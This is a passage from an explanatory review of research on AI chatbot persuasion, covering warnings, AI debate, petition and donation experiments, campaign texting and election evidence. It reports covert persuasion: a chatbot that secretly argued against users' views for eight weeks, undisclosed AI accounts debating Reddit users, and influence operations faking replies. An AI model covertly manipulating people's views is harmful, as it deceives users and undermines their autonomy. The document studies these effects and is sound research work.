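If the difference is real, the subject matter could explain it. Orchinik and Rand suggest that factual beliefs may respond differently from political attitudes, where both sides usually have reasonable arguments. A warning about selective evidence gives the Dunmarsh resident a good reason to withhold agreement, because she can assume there is a case against the speed limit she hasn't heard. But someone who has just learned why the Apollo flag seemed to wave has an explanation that works whatever the chatbot's motives.

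The subject can't fully explain this, because economic misconceptions are also largely factual and a warning did reduce the AI's effect on those. The warning's wording may matter more. Knowing that the AI wants to change her mind gives a believer no reason to think its evidence is bad, and she would learn its aim anyway as soon as it disagreed with her. The other three warnings mentioned bias, selection or concealment, which are all reasons to distrust the evidence itself.

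Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same two warnings on people discussing policies and people discussing conspiracy theories. On each subject, some people would be told only that the AI is meant to persuade them, and others that it may leave out evidence for the other side. If the second warning weakened persuasion on both subjects and the first weakened it on neither, the wording would be the right explanation.

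### Letting an opponent answer

A listener who lacks the time or knowledge to answer 37 claims could have a second AI answer them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge whether statements about COVID-19 were true. In half of the 896 sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer that was about as likely to be wrong as right. In the other half, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Participants could question the AIs in both setups.

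Judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. When they heard a single adviser instead, their accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. A single adviser lowered accuracy most when it argued for a wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one. Only 49.3% of those judges still had the right answer at the end.

The benefit was clearest among people with mainstream views about COVID-19. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Debate's accuracy advantage was smaller among sceptics (4.7 percentage points) and could have been due to chance.

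A debate works more like a correction than like a cut in the number of claims, which may well be higher with two advisers than with one. An opponent can expose a false or misleading claim while the listener is still making up her mind, and seeing that the evidence is disputed also makes her more vigilant. A human opponent could in principle challenge the AI's claims too, but someone typing 54 words in a minute and a half could answer only a small part of what the AI writes.

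The COVID-19 statements had correct answers, so the researchers could tell whether the judges had improved. But a speed limit is partly a question of values, and two equally persuasive chatbots might leave the resident's opinion unchanged. She could still learn something, because the second chatbot would have a reason to look for the bypass near Eastlow and mention it, so she wouldn't have to think of it herself.

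## Does claim volume also change behaviour, and does it matter outside paid studies?

Chatbots that argue with facts can get people to act, but the facts don't seem to be the main reason. In experiments with real petitions, prompting the chatbot to use information was among the best of eight strategies at raising support for a cause, but it gained the fewest signatures. Outside paid studies, the number of claims probably matters less than whether anyone starts the conversation, since few people reply to persuasive chatbots unless they are paid.

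### Signing a real petition

Most AI persuasion experiments end with people rating their opinion on a scale. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign a real petition. The ten petitions came from organisations such as the Woodland Trust, which wanted more protection for trees, and the Electoral Reform Society, which wanted seats in parliament to match votes.

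A computer assigned each participant one petition and a chatbot, which either tried to persuade them to sign it or discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes. To count as having signed, people had to enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and submit the form.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | September 2025 | March 2026 |
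|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Chose the petition's organisation for a charity payment | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of their own bonus donated to it | +4.9 percentage points | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money for it | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The effect on clicking is no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, is excluded. The effect on signing is much more reliable. It is also harder to explain as politeness, because handing over an email address is a bigger commitment than giving a higher rating.

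However, the control group's chatbot never asked anyone to sign. Some of the 19.7 points may therefore come from the request itself rather than the arguments. Researchers could measure how much by testing a chatbot that describes the petition in one sentence and asks for a signature.

### Facts moved opinions more than signatures

Opinion experiments may be a poor guide to behaviour. In two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots that raised support most did not reliably gain the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

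Both correlations come from too few cases to show that the two effects are unrelated. A standard formula gives a confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the correlation of 0.05, and roughly −0.6 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.18.

The results for learning show a clearer contrast between supporting the petition and signing it. In the first experiment, the types of chatbot that people said they learned more from also tended to raise support for the petition more, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between learning and signing was −0.15. The correlations in the second experiment were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16.

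The best evidence comes from comparing prompts, because the computer assigned them at random. The table shows how much each strategy in the second experiment increased signing.

| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Effect on signing, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Combined ("mega") | Chose freely among the other seven | +23.7 |
| Concrete plans | Helped the person decide when, where and how to act | +21.2 |
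| Growing commitment | Moved from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotion, identity, regret, or facts about what a signature achieves | Used one of these four approaches | between +16.2 and +20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Gave facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause | +16.2 |

In the first experiment, too, the information prompt raised support more than other prompts did (0.20 versus 0.07 standard deviations) but raised signing by about the same amount (12 versus 13 percentage points).

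These results are indirect evidence about claim volume, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the number of claims separately. They relied on the *Science* study's finding that the information prompt greatly increases that number. Even the weakest strategy added 16.2 points. A claim-heavy conversation can gain many signatures, but other strategies seem to work at least as well in the same seven minutes.

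### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the split with a distinction from political science between persuasion, which changes the minds of people who aren't convinced, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

Suppose there is a petition for the 20 mph limit in Dunmarsh. The resident opposes the limit. The collision figures from Eastlow might raise her support from 15 to 25 out of 100, but she still won't sign. Her neighbour has wanted the limit for years but has never got round to signing. The figures add little to what he already believes, but a chatbot that asks whether he could sign before dinner might get him to do it.

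The data fit this explanation. The effect on opinion was concentrated among people who had not strongly supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had. The researchers checked that this wasn't simply because supporters had no room left to move up the scale. But the analysis was exploratory, and it counted people as supporters only if they scored above 5 out of 7, so the other group included some who mildly agreed as well as outright opponents.

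If the explanation is right, a long list of facts should help more in a campaign where opponents' votes count, such as a referendum on the speed limit, than in one that needs only people who already agree, such as a petition drive.

### Facts about what a donation achieves

The donation experiment in the 2026 contest seems to contradict the petition results, because an AI with an information prompt did very well. Hackenburg and colleagues set Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking for about ten minutes, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

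Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI also raised the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average.

But the prompt told the AI to give a different kind of fact, explaining what an individual donation achieves, which the researchers call "impact-efficacy" information. In Dunmarsh, "there were 41 collisions last year" is a fact about the issue, while "the council must debate any petition with 500 signatures, and this one has 470" is about what one more signature could do. A claim count doesn't distinguish between them, but the second gives the neighbour a better reason to sign today.

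The two sets of results are compatible because the petition experiments compared prompts, while the donation experiment compared an AI using one prompt with people. In the donation experiment, the AI might have raised just as much without the facts. When participants rated how their partner had tried to persuade them, the AI's largest leads over people were for helping them plan (15.0 points out of 100) and building commitment (12.6), followed by giving facts about impact (10.3).

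The petition experiments also suggest that the kind of fact makes only a modest difference. The strategy that explained what a signature achieves outperformed the one that gave facts about the issue by at most 4.4 percentage points, and at least three other strategies gained more signatures. To settle whether the kind of fact matters for donations, researchers would need to have one chatbot use equal numbers of claims of each kind and compare the amounts raised.

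About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people from the donation experiment another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. Fading matters less for a single donation than for an opinion, because the charity already has the money, whereas a campaign needs a voter's change of mind to last until election day.

### Who replies when nobody is paying?

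Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot for money. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that people must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Paid experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, and measure whether they accept it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and considers getting someone's attention much harder.

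The available figures support that view. Political campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (under 1%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

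A simple formula shows why this matters for claim volume:

average shift among everyone contacted = share who talk × effect on those who talk

Suppose that 1.7% of the voters contacted talk to the chatbot and that each conversation shifts their views by about 14 points, as the unconstrained AI did in the 2026 contest. The average shift among everyone contacted would be 0.24 points. The constrained AI, which made a third as many claims, was 4.2 points less persuasive, so its average shift would be 0.17 points. But if its shorter messages doubled the share of people who talked to it, its average would rise to 0.33 points, higher than the unconstrained AI's.

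Nobody seems to have tested whether dense messages attract unpaid readers or drive them away. Someone who asks a chatbot about a speed limit may want a detailed answer, while someone who gets an unexpected text from a campaign may delete anything longer than two lines.

Chatbots can still be useful to campaigns despite low response rates. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (Watson, 2026) reports that they can hold thousands of conversations a day. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and about $100 with traditional methods, but they found traditional methods much easier to scale up. Their chatbots were not especially dense, typically writing fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the unconstrained AI in the 2026 contest put into one message.

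According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the industry expect AI to transform campaigning, while others think that political texts are annoying and that AI won't change that. Annoyance could lose a campaign support as well as replies. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most persuasion research leaves out whether people regard such outreach as legitimate.

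Some people do seek out arguments without being paid. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses comments from a field experiment in which unidentified researchers secretly used AI accounts to debate these users, until an ethical backlash stopped them. The experiment shows that AI can find people to debate without paying them, but mainly where they have already volunteered to have their minds changed. An analysis of the AI's comments also can't measure how many minds it changed.

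### What the 2026 elections can tell us

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, its effects should have shown up in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. Yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing towards Republicans would have led polls to underestimate Republicans.

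This is weak evidence about chatbots and even weaker evidence about claim volume. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a voter's objection or supply 37 claims. Elections also depend on so many other things that a small effect wouldn't be visible in the results. If 1.7% of voters talked to a chatbot and a tenth of those changed their vote, that would be 0.17% of voters, far too few to detect from polling errors.

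Tadepalli also cites covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on these, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many faked replies to their own posts. Producing text easily doesn't guarantee an audience, but these operations mostly failed too early to test whether a conversation would persuade anyone.

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion but adds "probably", which fits the evidence better. No effects have been visible in elections so far, but small or local ones could easily have been missed.

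### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, while another used an ordinary chatbot. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

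| Treatment | Change in attitude, standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of secret persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The single conversation had more than ten times the effect of the eight weeks. Since the computer assigned people at random, the weak result for secret persuasion can't be due to unusually stubborn participants. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

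The most likely reason for the difference is that the policy seldom came up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may go weeks without mentioning taxes. But secrecy might also have weakened the arguments, because a chatbot that answers a passing remark with a dozen facts against the user's view would reveal its aim. Comparing the number of claims about the policy in each group would help separate the two explanations.

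The result also covers only one policy and a chatbot that waited for an opportunity to promote it. A biased chatbot would have a much better opportunity to persuade someone who asks which candidate to vote for, because that person has already chosen the topic. But most people may rarely ask. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that people will keep consuming relatively little political news even when AI use is widespread.

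### Evidence in everyday chats

Chatbots tend to answer questions with reasons and evidence, even without instructions to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five AI models, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge. One of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the persuasive techniques in each reply.

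Without being told to persuade, AI models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same questions. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% of the human comments. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. Telling the models to persuade raised their use of logical appeals to 77.4% and nearly eliminated prompts for the user to reflect.

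The figure is almost 100% partly because the definition is broad and counts encouragement and compliments as techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues measured how the models wrote, with an AI playing the user. They did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or count fact-checkable claims.

Still, the audit shows how claim-heavy persuasion could reach people without a campaign having to find them. If the Dunmarsh resident asks a chatbot whether 20 mph limits work, she will probably get an answer based on reasons and evidence, and she might read all of it because this time she wanted to know.
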